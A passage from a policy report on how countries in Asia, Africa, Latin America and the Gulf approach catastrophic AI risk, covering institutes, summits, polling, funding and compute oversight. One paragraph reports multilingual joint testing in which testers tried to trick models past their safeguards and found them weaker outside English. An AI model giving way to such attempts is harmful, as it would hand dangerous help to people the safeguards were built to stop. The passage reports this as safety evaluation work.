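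The new name describes the work well enough, but it also follows a trend. Britain's institute now has "security" in its title, and the American one has "standards and innovation". According to Segun and colleagues, AI safety includes unintended harm, whereas AI security is mainly about malicious interference and cyber defence. A body that took "security" literally would study criminals who misuse a model but could overlook a model that misleads its own developer.

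| Member | Institute | What it gets from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Since February 2024 | Joint tests, including in Japanese |
| Singapore | Since May 2024 | A leading role in multilingual and agent tests |
| South Korea | Since November 2024 | Joint tests, including in Korean |
| Canada | Since November 2024 | Partners for a small research programme |
| Australia | Announced November 2025; in-house testing planned from April 2026 | Methods for a new team; possible access to labs through partners |
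| Kenya | None as of August 2025 | A seat, and tests in Kiswahili |

Joint testing is the main practical benefit. In an exercise led by Singapore and Japan and published in June 2025, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Korean and Telugu. They translated several thousand prompts and checked whether the models refused harmful requests on subjects such as crime and private data. They also tried to trick the models into dropping their safeguards. On average, the safeguards were somewhat less effective in languages other than English. Another exercise tested agents for fraud, data leaks and cyber risks.

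Such testing is useful to a country like Kenya, whose citizens may use a model in a language its developer barely tested. The harms tested fall well short of catastrophe, but the method would carry over. A tester who can ask in Kiswahili how to commit a burglary, and score whether the model refuses, could do the same with questions about pathogens, with a biologist's help and secure storage for the answers.

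Membership doesn't give a country computers or access to unreleased models. The British and American institutes got that access through their own agreements with developers. Segun and colleagues cite an estimate that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and they argue that the shortage makes it hard for African groups to run large automated evaluations. Kenya's representative has been Philip Thigo, a diplomat who is the president's special envoy on technology. He can discuss test results but has no laboratory in Kenya to repeat the tests.

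Australia, like Kenya, joined without an institute. It announced one about eighteen months later, and had the money to catch up. Segun and colleagues want an African institute, which would let a group of countries share the cost.

*Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Digital Watch's record of a session at India's AI summit, summarises Thigo's complaint that Kenya is the network's only member from the Global South. Singapore, another member, arguably counts too, since it belongs to the Group of 77 developing countries at the UN. But his point holds for poorer countries, and it means that India, which hosted the summit, was not a member.

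### Singapore and Canada pay for research

Singapore has made itself a place where rivals can discuss AI safety. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers, including people from American and Chinese institutions. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers how to assess a system's risks, build one that behaves as intended, and monitor and intervene once it is running. Loss of control is central to it. American and Chinese laboratories would both benefit from a reliable way to stop a model, even though they may not want to share ways of making one more capable.

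The document lists research problems, but no company has to work on them. Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance for most companies. Its framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to keep a named person responsible for it. This is sensible advice for preventing something like the Medicare breach, but OpenAI did not have to follow it. Singapore keeps its binding powers for banks and critical computer systems.

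Canada lies outside the regions covered here, but it is a useful comparison because it is a rich country that also depends mainly on models from abroad. Its government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, which died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. By then the government had launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with C$50 million over five years, to fund academic research and carry out government projects. The institute survived because it needed a budget but not a statute, though without a statute it can't require developers to cooperate.

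### India changes the subject

India decided against a new AI law for now. Its *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 rely on existing legislation and voluntary measures, but they list loss of control among the risks, alongside malicious use and threats to national security. In January 2025, the government had announced an AI safety institute, organised as a network of universities and other research bodies.

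The New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, made at the summit India hosted in February 2026, reflect the risks India puts first. Frontier companies promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop performance benchmarks in more languages. Digital Watch quotes Abhishek Singh, who works on the government's AI programme, arguing that identifying frontier risks isn't enough and that countries also need tools and benchmarks to address them. He pointed out that India has 22 official languages, while developers evaluate most models mainly in English.

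He is right about the tools, but neither promise requires a company to look for dangerous capabilities or tell a government when it finds one. In Seoul in 2024, companies had promised to define which risks were intolerable and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The summits have since grown much larger. At the Delhi session, UN official Quintin Chou-Lambert contrasted the narrow focus of the Bletchley meeting with discussions that now involve more than 100 countries. As more countries joined, the agenda expanded to include their concerns, and catastrophic risk became a smaller part of it.

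The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which research groups launched at the same summit, is a good example. Its founders include ITS-Rio, one of the two organisations behind the proposed Brazilian institute. The network has five main projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in many languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms;
- guidance on public procurement;
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs;
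- an assessment of AI tools for health workers.

One speaker, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, said that the phrase for "waters have broken" in some local languages translates literally as "thrown away water". An AI system that took the phrase literally could miss a medical emergency, and a mother or baby could die. Testing in English would not reveal the error. Though potentially fatal, this is a deployment harm, like nearly everything on the network's list.

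The two kinds of work needn't compete. A benchmark that measures whether a model understands a Malawian patient could also test whether the model refuses, in the same language, to help with a nerve agent. None of the five projects as announced includes such a test. Another speaker, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant, said that companies face no penalty for being unsafe, a problem that better benchmarks can't solve.

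### The Gulf hosts the computers

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, so they have endorsed an international text that names catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Their domestic documents are more general. Saudi Arabia's 2023 AI ethics principles sort systems by level of risk, as European rules do. The Emirates' 2024 AI charter has twelve principles, including safety, human oversight and "peaceful coexistence with AI".

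The most specific text from the Gulf is a frontier safety framework published in February 2025 by G42, the Abu Dhabi technology company behind the Emirates' giant data centre site. It sets capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber operations, and describes the safeguards G42 would apply if a model approached them. The framework followed from the commitments companies made in Seoul, which G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the developer of the Falcon models, had both signed. No Emirati regulator appears to have included these thresholds in any requirement.

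This is a missed opportunity, because a country that hosts large data centres has a form of leverage that Kenya and Brazil lack. South Korea's ministry depends on developers to reveal how much compute they used. A host could estimate it from the building. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 advanced chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they do 4 × 10^19, so a training run at the Korean and Californian threshold would take:

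10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

An operator would notice if one customer kept 100,000 chips busy for a month. The government could require the operator to report any such run and ask the customer for its safety tests, without knowing how many parameters the model had.

Gulf governments haven't done this because they are competing for customers and because American export licences already attach conditions to the chips. A Saudi bill published for consultation in 2025 would instead let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. That may help win business, but it could make it harder for the Saudi government to ask what is happening inside the data centres.

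### A seat for everyone at the UN

Pakistan, South Africa and Costa Rica are outside the institute network but can discuss AI governance at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for governments and others to discuss at the Dialogue.

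The resolution confines both to non-military AI, so neither can address the AU's scenario of rival armies provoking each other. The panel's reports are also meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can report that a country with few hospitals would suffer more from an engineered outbreak than a country with many, but it can't tell the country to test models or tell a developer to allow the tests.

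An independent summary of the evidence could still be very useful to a government with no AI specialists, which would otherwise have to rely on the companies that sell the models or on institutes that work for other governments.

### What has participation changed at home?

Segun and colleagues report that in Africa, only 26.8% of states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure suggests that governments there do very little without binding rules, but it is easy to misread out of context.

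The 26.8% figure refers only to African countries. It comes from the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which covered 138 countries and jurisdictions with a focus on human rights, according to IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. The index found evidence in 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. The true share across all 55 AU members could have been anywhere from 20% to 45%, depending on what the other 14 were doing.

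"Activity" was also defined broadly. A country counted if there was evidence of a government framework, a government action or work by non-state groups, so a university project could be enough. The category covers accuracy and reliability as well as safety. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds. Its government framework was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy to ensure systems operate in a "controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner". Activity did not have to concern weapons or loss of control, so the share of African countries working on catastrophic risk was probably much lower than 26.8%.

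The researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023. That period ended in the month of the Bletchley summit, before the AU strategy and the institute network existed, so the figure is a baseline and can't show whether taking part in either made a difference. It does suggest that Kenya was ahead of its neighbours before it joined the network, so its later activity would be weak evidence that membership had an effect.

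Many countries outside Africa are also unprepared. A 2025 index of 40 countries by two Chinese research centres found a widespread lack of preparedness for existential risks from AI, according to a summary by ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association.

The order of events suggests that non-binding commitments had more effect in richer countries. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, opened its institute in November and passed its AI law in December. Australia agreed to join a network of institutes and later created its own, which the government now wants to involve in enforcing a law. In both countries the voluntary step came first and left the government with people who knew how to test a model. This doesn't show that the voluntary steps caused the laws. Korean legislators had been discussing AI bills for years and could draw on the EU's example, and Australia's plans also owe much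 to the Medicare breach.

Elsewhere, signing a voluntary summit text has so far led only to other voluntary steps. Indonesia and the Philippines signed in Seoul and then joined ASEAN AI Safe. Nigeria and Rwanda also signed, and both belong to the AU, whose strategy two months later left biological weapons out of its safety chapter. Vietnam signed neither summit text, yet it is the ASEAN member whose law now requires companies to report serious AI incidents. Its government wanted to regulate AI for its own reasons, and signing a summit text seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for adopting binding rules.

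## Why is catastrophic risk prominent in some policy cultures and absent in others?

Summit signatures don't distinguish South Korea and Australia from Brazil, Kenya or the Emirates, and no single explanation covers all of these countries. The explanation that fits best is that catastrophic risk enters policy where someone close to the drafters makes a point of raising it and a public body can act on it. Public worry fits the pattern badly, although many people assume it drives such rules.

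The outcome to explain is whether a government has given anyone a task, such as a duty for developers, tests for an institute or instructions for banks. Eight explanations compete, and each predicts something different:

- Domestic ambition: governments that want frontier models of their own will regulate them, and others won't bother.
- Borrowed templates: a country's rules will cover whatever the foreign law behind them covered.
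- Development priorities: the poorer the country, the less attention catastrophe will get.
- Experience of dependency: countries that have long relied on foreign technology will care more about who owns AI than about what it might do.
- State capacity: concern will appear where public bodies have technical staff.
- Public worry: the most anxious publics will get the strictest rules.
- Expert communities: concern will follow organised groups that work on catastrophic risk.
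- Exposure: governments will act after an AI system has harmed them.

### Ambition and borrowing

The ambition theory fits South Korea very well but fits several other countries poorly. South Korea's government wants the country to rank third in AI, and it wrote a duty for frontier models before it thought any model qualified. Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates also support national models, but none has such a duty. Australia has no frontier developer, yet it has promised broader duties than South Korea's.

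Part of the difficulty is that ambition to build large models has opposing effects on policy. Officials who fund these models learn more about them, but they also acquire a domestic industry to protect. Korea's Article 32, with its narrow conditions and small fine, looks like a product of both pressures. Ambition may explain why a government thinks about frontier models at all, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the government will restrain them.

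Borrowing from the EU explains the shape of Latin America's bills but not what they omit, because most of the drafters could have read the EU's chapter on models. Africa offers a cleaner test because drafters there borrowed less, and their policies can evidently omit catastrophic risk too. Okolo and Raji (2026) point out in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the African Union's strategy sorts risks into four categories of its own: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. An engineered pathogen has no obvious place among them. One of the main Nigerian bills they discuss relies on ethical principles and doesn't grade risks at all.

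Templates for frontier rules were also easy to find. An American executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and the EU's lower threshold was public by 2024. South Korea adopted a threshold, but its neighbours did not, although the same texts were available to them. Templates save drafters work only once they already want a rule.

### Development and dependency

In July 2026 the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is mainly about the ability to build, govern and benefit from AI. That autumn a South Centre researcher named Danish compared governments' speeches at the UN. According to the summary on the South Centre's *Artificial Intelligence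 (AI)* page, he found that countries of the Global South were much more positive about AI's benefits than those of the North, despite growing talk of existential risk.

The chair counted 128 delegations that raised AI at that session, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Many of them asked who designs AI, who benefits from it and who is accountable for the harm it causes. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected to developing countries being treated as "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

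The idea that richer countries focus more on catastrophic risk fits the African Union's strategy and India's summit commitments, but it fits less well elsewhere. Chile, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are high-income economies that impose no duties on frontier models, while Vietnam, which is poorer than all three, requires developers to report serious incidents, including some near misses. Speeches can also be a poor guide to a country's policy. South Korea regulates frontier models, but Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that its president, Lee Jae Myung, concentrated at the UN on the danger that AI's benefits would be spread unevenly.

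Dependency is related to poverty but distinct from it. Before the Geneva meeting, two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement arguing that AI had consolidated "the neocolonial structures of development". The extracts in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) concern ownership and include the claim that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. At the UN, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made a similar complaint about big technology companies.

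However, a history of dependency doesn't have to lead a country away from concern about catastrophic risk, since a government that distrusts foreign companies has good reason to ask for their safety tests. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, co-written by Cecil Abungu of Kenya's ILINA Program, begins with economic hardship, armed conflict, enduring authoritarianism and cultural subordination. It then argues that developers have no foolproof way to keep the most advanced models in line with human values, and that failure could kill many people, possibly everyone.

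Australia depends on foreign models as much as Brazil does, and it has promised independent evaluation. Dependence on foreign models seems to influence which remedy a government asks for more than whether it recognizes catastrophic risk. The remedy might be a share of the industry, a say in decisions, or access to model testing.

### Capacity and exposure

State capacity is a good predictor of which countries have an AI safety institute. The members of the international network with working institutes are all rich. Okolo and Raji describe the obstacles poorer countries face: trained researchers emigrate, universities lack computing power, and only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. About 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. A ministry can write a strategy with a few officials and a consultant, but that isn't enough to test a model.

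Capacity predicts laws much less well. Singapore and Japan can test advanced models, but neither imposes a duty on frontier models. Capacity also differs from national income, because it depends on whether the agency responsible for a particular risk has staff and authority. India's central bank, for example, was supervising banks' cyber security long before the country had an AI safety institute.

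The Medicare breach is the only strong evidence that exposure to incidents explains the difference, and even there ministers had announced legislation before they knew about the breach. Korea passed its law without a comparable event, and Asia's financial supervisors already had powers they could use in response to a warning alone. An incident can speed up a government that is already acting. Whether it could prompt a government to start is unknown, because no government in these regions is publicly known to have had an incident before it began to act.

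The absence of known incidents elsewhere is also weak evidence, because it partly reflects how hard anyone has looked. Australia learned of its breach almost by chance, and another country's health ministry might have suffered the same intrusion without ever finding out.

### What the pollsters asked

Pollsters have asked about AI in most of the relevant countries, so public worry is easier to test than the other explanations. The widest survey is the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity. In 2021 it covered 125,000 people in 121 countries. Gallup described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked respondents whether it would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years".

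*AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of people in the region expected AI mostly to help and 27% expected it mostly to harm. Worldwide, 39% expected it to help. Vietnam was the most hopeful country in the region at 50%, just ahead of Thailand and Singapore, while in Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia more people expected harm than help. Public worry does not explain which of these countries passed binding rules, since Vietnam has an AI law and the three more worried countries do not, although Malaysia volunteered to host ASEAN's safety network.

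Four years later, however, Malaysia and Indonesia were among the world's most optimistic countries about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Opinion may well have shifted once people had used chatbots, but the newer question was about the benefits and drawbacks of AI products and services, not harm to a whole country over 20 years. The sample also matters. In the 2021 poll, 53% of Southeast Asians with a university-level education expected AI to help, compared with 26% of those with only primary schooling, so a survey that over-represents graduates will overstate optimism.

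The Pew Research Center asked a more general question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and ran a separate survey in the United States. The figures below come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

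| Country | More concerned than excited | Have heard a lot about AI | Duty on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 49% | 44% | Promised |
| Brazil | 48% | 22% | In a bill, with no test for dangerous capabilities |
| Mexico | 35% | 19% | None |
| Indonesia | 32% | 18% | None |
| Kenya | 31% | 12% | None |
| Japan | 28% | 53% | None |
| Nigeria | 24% | 17% | None |
| India | 19% | 14% | None |
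| South Korea | 16% | 21% | In force |

South Korea was the least worried of all 25 countries and has the only duty in force. Its low figure masks considerable ambivalence, since 61% of Koreans were equally concerned and excited, but Japan's figure also masks ambivalence. Levels of worry in Australia and Brazil differ by only one point, but their governments have taken different approaches.

Brazil's ranking also depends on the question asked. In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists Brazil among the four countries most inclined to expect AI to improve society. A Brazilian can reasonably be uneasy about AI in daily life and still expect it to do good overall. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, confirms that the same people often feel both excited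 and nervous.

### Unease is not fear of catastrophe

The share of people who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI doesn't show how many are worried about catastrophic risk. A musician who fears for her royalties and a virologist who fears an engineered pathogen would both count as concerned, though only the virologist is worried about a catastrophe. An engineer who is delighted with AI overall but thinks it has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a disaster would count as excited.

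Where researchers have asked about particular worries, everyday ones tend to dominate. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) tracks worry about losing work to AI, using answers from over 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023. Reported concern peaked in 2018, probably in part because the pollsters had changed the question. In a more recent survey of 1,864 adults under 36 in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve education, according to Stuff (2026), a South African technology site.

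The clearest evidence that unease about AI differs from fear of catastrophe comes from Western countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports widespread negative feeling about the technology. Yet when asked to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% of people included robots or AI, while more than half chose nuclear war.

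Few pollsters have asked people in Asia, Africa or Latin America about severe harm from AI. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, contains 161 questions on general feelings about AI, asked in 37 countries. It has 13 on extinction or catastrophe and 12 on superintelligence and loss of control, each set covering ten countries. Questions on support for mandatory safety testing cover only two countries. In most countries in these regions, nobody can say how worried citizens are about catastrophe.

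Zhang and Johnson report that loss of human control was among the most common fears in the multi-country Public First poll, along with job losses and misuse, and that many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. *Click, Trust, Rule* (2025), a set of slides, describes the method of a second survey, conducted online in 16 economies in February and March 2025. About half of its respondents trusted AI used for narrow tasks such as translation, but Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) report in *Ipsos Global Survey* that confidence fell when people heard terms such as "super intelligence". This drop is some evidence of latent concern, though people may only have been reacting to an alarming term.

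The same survey found that about three-quarters of people in Africa and the Middle East trusted AI, and that support for regulating it was strongest there. But online panels miss many people in a country like Kenya, where only 12% of those Pew interviewed face to face had heard a lot about AI. People can also support regulation while thinking the current safeguards are adequate. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in emerging economies are more likely to think so, which would give a minister little reason to add more.

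Australia is the exception, with several polls that separate one severe harm from another.

- In July 2025 researchers at the Australian National University asked people to rate 15 threats over the next decade. "The use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people and businesses" came top, with 77% calling it major or moderate (Startup Daily (2025) has the ranking).
- In October 2025 the polling firm Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". A quarter said yes, up from 20% in 2023.
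- In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% thought the potential risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024.

Three in four Australians worried about deliberate attacks, but only one in four saw any risk of extinction, even though someone who put the odds at one in a thousand could have answered yes. Both surveys came before the Medicare breach. In an earlier survey of 1,141 Australians, from January and February 2024, respondents judged preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes to be the government's top priority on AI. Public concern about severe harm therefore didn't stop ministers from shelving their mandatory guardrails in December 2025.

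The public wasn't paying much attention either. Early in 2026, only 9% of Australians had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, according to the Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,010 people. Opinion of this sort gives ministers permission to act, but it puts little pressure on them to fund an institute that most people haven't heard of.

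### The people who raise the subject

Australia did have people lobbying on AI risk. Australians for AI Safety, a campaign coordinated by the charity Good Ancestors, names catastrophic risk in its statement of aims. Before the 2025 election it scored the parties on AI policy and complained that Australia had not created the institute it had promised, according to its press release *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The government announced the institute that November. In January 2026 Noetel (2026), a University of Queensland researcher, called for mandatory testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Ten months later the government's six duties included close equivalents of all of these except whistleblower protection.

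That sequence suggests influence but doesn't prove it. The same campaigners were active when ministers dropped the guardrails, and civil servants could have taken all of these ideas from California or Brussels. Expert groups probably influenced policy by having detailed proposals ready when a breach suddenly created demand for them.

Kenya and Argentina fit this explanation poorly, because both have an expert community but neither has rules on frontier models. The ILINA Program studies severe AI risks from an African point of view, and Abungu also co-wrote the proposal to define a catastrophe as a loss of 5% of GDP. Another African group, the Global Center on AI Governance, runs an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, but its best-known project is the rights-based *Global Index on Responsible AI*. A Kenyan official looking for advice could hear different priorities from the two groups.

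The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America, with a couple of hundred members around the University of Buenos Aires. It runs courses, a reading club and a six-month scholarship for new researchers. Its members have written about monitoring a model's reasoning and about tests for weapons-related capabilities. Many of the people it trains will have to go abroad for a job. Because its work is mostly training and technical research, often done by volunteers in short bursts, it is unlikely to have influenced a bill yet.

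The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a Spanish-speaking research group on global catastrophes, works more directly on policy. Its 2024 review describes surveys of biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries and a report on the region's catastrophic risks with a foreword by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo (ORCG, 2024). ORCG also took part in working groups for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI models. A group concerned with Latin America therefore had a formal way to contribute to EU rules, while bills in Brazil and Chile went ahead with no test for the dangers it studies.

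Someone has to raise catastrophic risk for it to enter policy, but it doesn't have to be an advocacy group. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, concentrates on training officials and bringing experts together, but there is no good public evidence that such work led to ASEAN's page on frontier risks or the name of its safety network. In South Korea, the reported case for Article 32 came from the ministry, and no outside campaign for it is apparent.

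### Who pays

The funding is easiest to trace in Latin America, where most of the money for catastrophic-risk work on AI comes from a few foreign philanthropies linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The largest is Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has given groups in the region roughly $800,000 in total, enough to run Australia's small institute for about two months. National science councils pay for plenty of AI research but don't seem to have a budget line for AI safety.

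These groups are fragile because they rely on so few donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its philanthropic arm collapsed too, and organisers in Latin America cancelled programmes. Two of the region's best-known training schemes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have since closed. At the end of 2024, ORCG had money for its AI work only through 2025 and was appealing for donations for the rest. If a ministry takes three years to write a regulation, the expert groups it consulted at the start may have disbanded by the time it finishes.

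Foreign funding also reduces these groups' credibility. A legislator who hears a warning about pathogens from a group with a single American donor can reasonably ask whose priorities it reflects, especially if foreign experts have often come to her country with their agenda already set. Universities may avoid working with these groups for the same reason, which makes the groups even more reliant on the donor. Some critics also think such work draws attention away from present harms.

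The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't determine whether the warnings are right. If a group in São Paulo shows that a model explains nerve agents in Portuguese after refusing in English, another laboratory can repeat the test regardless of who funded it. Other fields also receive foreign money. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body, has supported that same rights-based index. A donor's influence on the choice of questions is harder to check, because nobody can repeat a study that was never commissioned. Publishing the source of every grant would help somewhat, but even a minority share of funding from a local university or science council would help more, since it could keep some of the staff employed after the donor left.

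These groups are also difficult to use as evidence because funders may prefer places with strong universities, English-speaking researchers and responsive officials. An expert community could then be a sign that a country was already receptive.

### Eight explanations, two duties

In these regions, only South Korea has a duty on frontier models in force, and only Australia has firmly promised one that covers dangerous capabilities. Both countries are rich, have AI safety institutes and are close to the United States, so comparing them can't show which of these factors mattered. Japan shares all three but has no such duty. The absence of a breach like Australia's can't alone explain this, because Korea didn't have one either.

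There are too few cases for a more formal analysis. Eight explanations, each present or absent, allow 2^8 = 256 combinations, but fewer than thirty governments in these regions have done enough on AI to compare. Many combinations never occur. For example, no poor country has a well-staffed institute, so researchers cannot observe the effect of capacity without wealth.

Several of the explanations are also correlated with each other. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI, so income statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in awareness. Richer countries also generally have better-staffed regulators and laboratories. A study that attributed an AI law to public awareness might therefore be detecting the effect of higher tax revenue.

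The explanation favoured here is that somebody near the drafters has to raise the subject. Its weakness is that it is easy to find such a person after a law has passed and to assume there was none where no law passed. Such an absence is best documented in Brazil, where the amendments and submissions are public. For most of the Gulf and much of Africa, the evidence of who told ministers what is too thin to rule anything out.

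People often cite "culture" when they lack a more specific explanation for these differences, and the word can then cover institutions and economic interests. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) lists existential risk among the concerns of Western nations, and attributes Japan's positive view of AI mainly to the place of robots in everyday life. For the Middle East, the cultural influence it gives is political structure, which is an institution, with people seeing AI in terms of state control and surveillance. Its entry on South Africa describes an economic interest in keeping data and its profits in the local economy.

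Culture in the ordinary sense may still affect which warnings people find believable, but it changes slowly, and policy in these countries has changed quickly. In little more than two years, Australia proposed mandatory guardrails, shelved them, and promised a regulator for frontier AI.

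## Should countries that build no frontier models work on catastrophic risk?

There is a good case for countries that build no frontier models, such as Kenya or Peru, to do some work on catastrophic risk, even when the responsible minister has a small budget. The work would mainly help limit the damage at home, since most of the ways such a country might influence a foreign developer are weak.

### Four levers on a foreign developer

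Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) make the fullest argument that countries without frontier models can influence catastrophic risk, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, written at Kenya's ILINA Program. They object that research on AI catastrophe looks almost entirely at the United States, China and Europe. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could also affect whether dangerous AI gets built, through data centres, data labelling, the adaptation of open models, and diplomacy.

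A government has authority over the data centres on its territory. Abungu and his co-authors want host countries to make operators report large training runs and check who their customers are, with random inspections and heavy fines for failing to report. On state-backed supercomputers, such as India's AIRAWAT, the rules could require training to pause if the model showed dangerous capabilities.

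The paper cites an estimate that 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough for an AI supercomputer, taking 10 megawatts as the minimum. That figure is out of date because a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws well over 100 megawatts, and few countries have a site that big. Those that do, mostly in the Gulf and parts of Asia, have real leverage, but it gives them more information than control, since a developer that dislikes the rules can train somewhere else. The paper also accepts that American regulation is probably the key restraint on American companies.

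Data labelling gives these countries much less leverage. Developers improve their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Workers in countries such as Kenya do much of this labelling, for around $13 to $16 a day in one case the paper cites. The paper suggests that governments raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support and tax the contractors, which would make advanced AI more expensive to build.

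The sums are too small for that. Doubling a wage of $15 a day for 10,000 people who work 250 days a year would cost $37.5 million. That is 7.5% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin, and the leading developers earn many times more. They could also move the work or replace some of the labellers with AI feedback. Worse, human feedback is one of the main methods for making models refuse harmful requests, so if it cost more, a developer might cut back on safety. The workers may well deserve better pay and support, but that is a matter of labour policy.

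Anyone can download an open model and train it further, and doing so has become cheap. Abungu and colleagues describe a technique that cut the memory needed to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single high-end chip. They propose that developers who adapt the most advanced open models assess the risks, report problems to a government agency, and get approval before releasing a model if the risk looks severe.

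Such a rule would give India or Singapore some control over domestic companies, but none over the foreign laboratory that published the original weights. Criminals would ignore it. The paper concedes that the proposal needs well-resourced agencies, which most of the countries concerned lack.

Diplomacy has the best record. In 2001, with HIV spreading, South Africa and other developing countries persuaded members of the World Trade Organization to confirm that governments could license cheaper versions of patented medicines. In 2015 India helped secure a climate agreement that expects rich countries to take the lead in cutting emissions. But in both cases developing countries were mainly seeking more freedom or a lighter burden for themselves, whereas restraining a company in California requires the United States to agree. Nuclear disarmament is a closer comparison. Non-nuclear states have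 used treaty conferences for decades to press the nuclear powers to disarm, but those powers still have their weapons.

The paper's most persuasive point is that these countries can also increase the risk. If their governments come to believe that the most advanced AI is essential to development, they may support weaker international rules. They may also relax their own rules, and even a country with little leverage can attract developers who want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

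### The same model, a weaker state

Abungu's later paper, written with four colleagues for the Canadian think tank CIGI, depends less on leverage. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* argues that advanced AI would do more damage where institutions are already weak. Companies that moved office work to cheaper countries could bring it home and automate it. Foreign powers that reportedly supply drones to the factions in Sudan could later supply more autonomous weapons by the same routes. A government could spy on its opponents more easily if the courts were corrupt and no agency enforced data protection.

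The CIGI paper acknowledges that these countries could do little alone. If a government blocked a dangerous online model, people could get around the block with a virtual private network, and the data centres running the model might be abroad. In 2024 its authors knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They therefore want countries to act while developers are still building the technology, by appointing expert groups on advanced AI, writing the risks into national policy, and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments.

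The shortage of money and expertise that makes a country vulnerable also makes it hard for the country to do what the paper recommends. But vulnerability is still a reason to work on catastrophic risk, even if nothing the country tries can stop a foreign company from releasing a model, because its government can still decide how many hospitals have oxygen and spare generators.

### Four officials

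A shortage of skilled staff is harder to fix than a shortage of money, which a donor may provide. If a digital ministry has four officials who understand AI and two of them spend the year on the risk of losing control of AI systems, the state has only two left for all its other AI work. That work includes checking whether the benefits system wrongly cuts off widows, an error the ministry could correct within weeks.

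A poor country could also wait for others to do the work. If American and British institutes test whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, Malawi benefits from any safeguard that follows without paying for it. Waiting makes sense for research whose results apply everywhere, but it fails for local work such as writing an emergency plan for a hospital in Blantyre, which no British institute will do.

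### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

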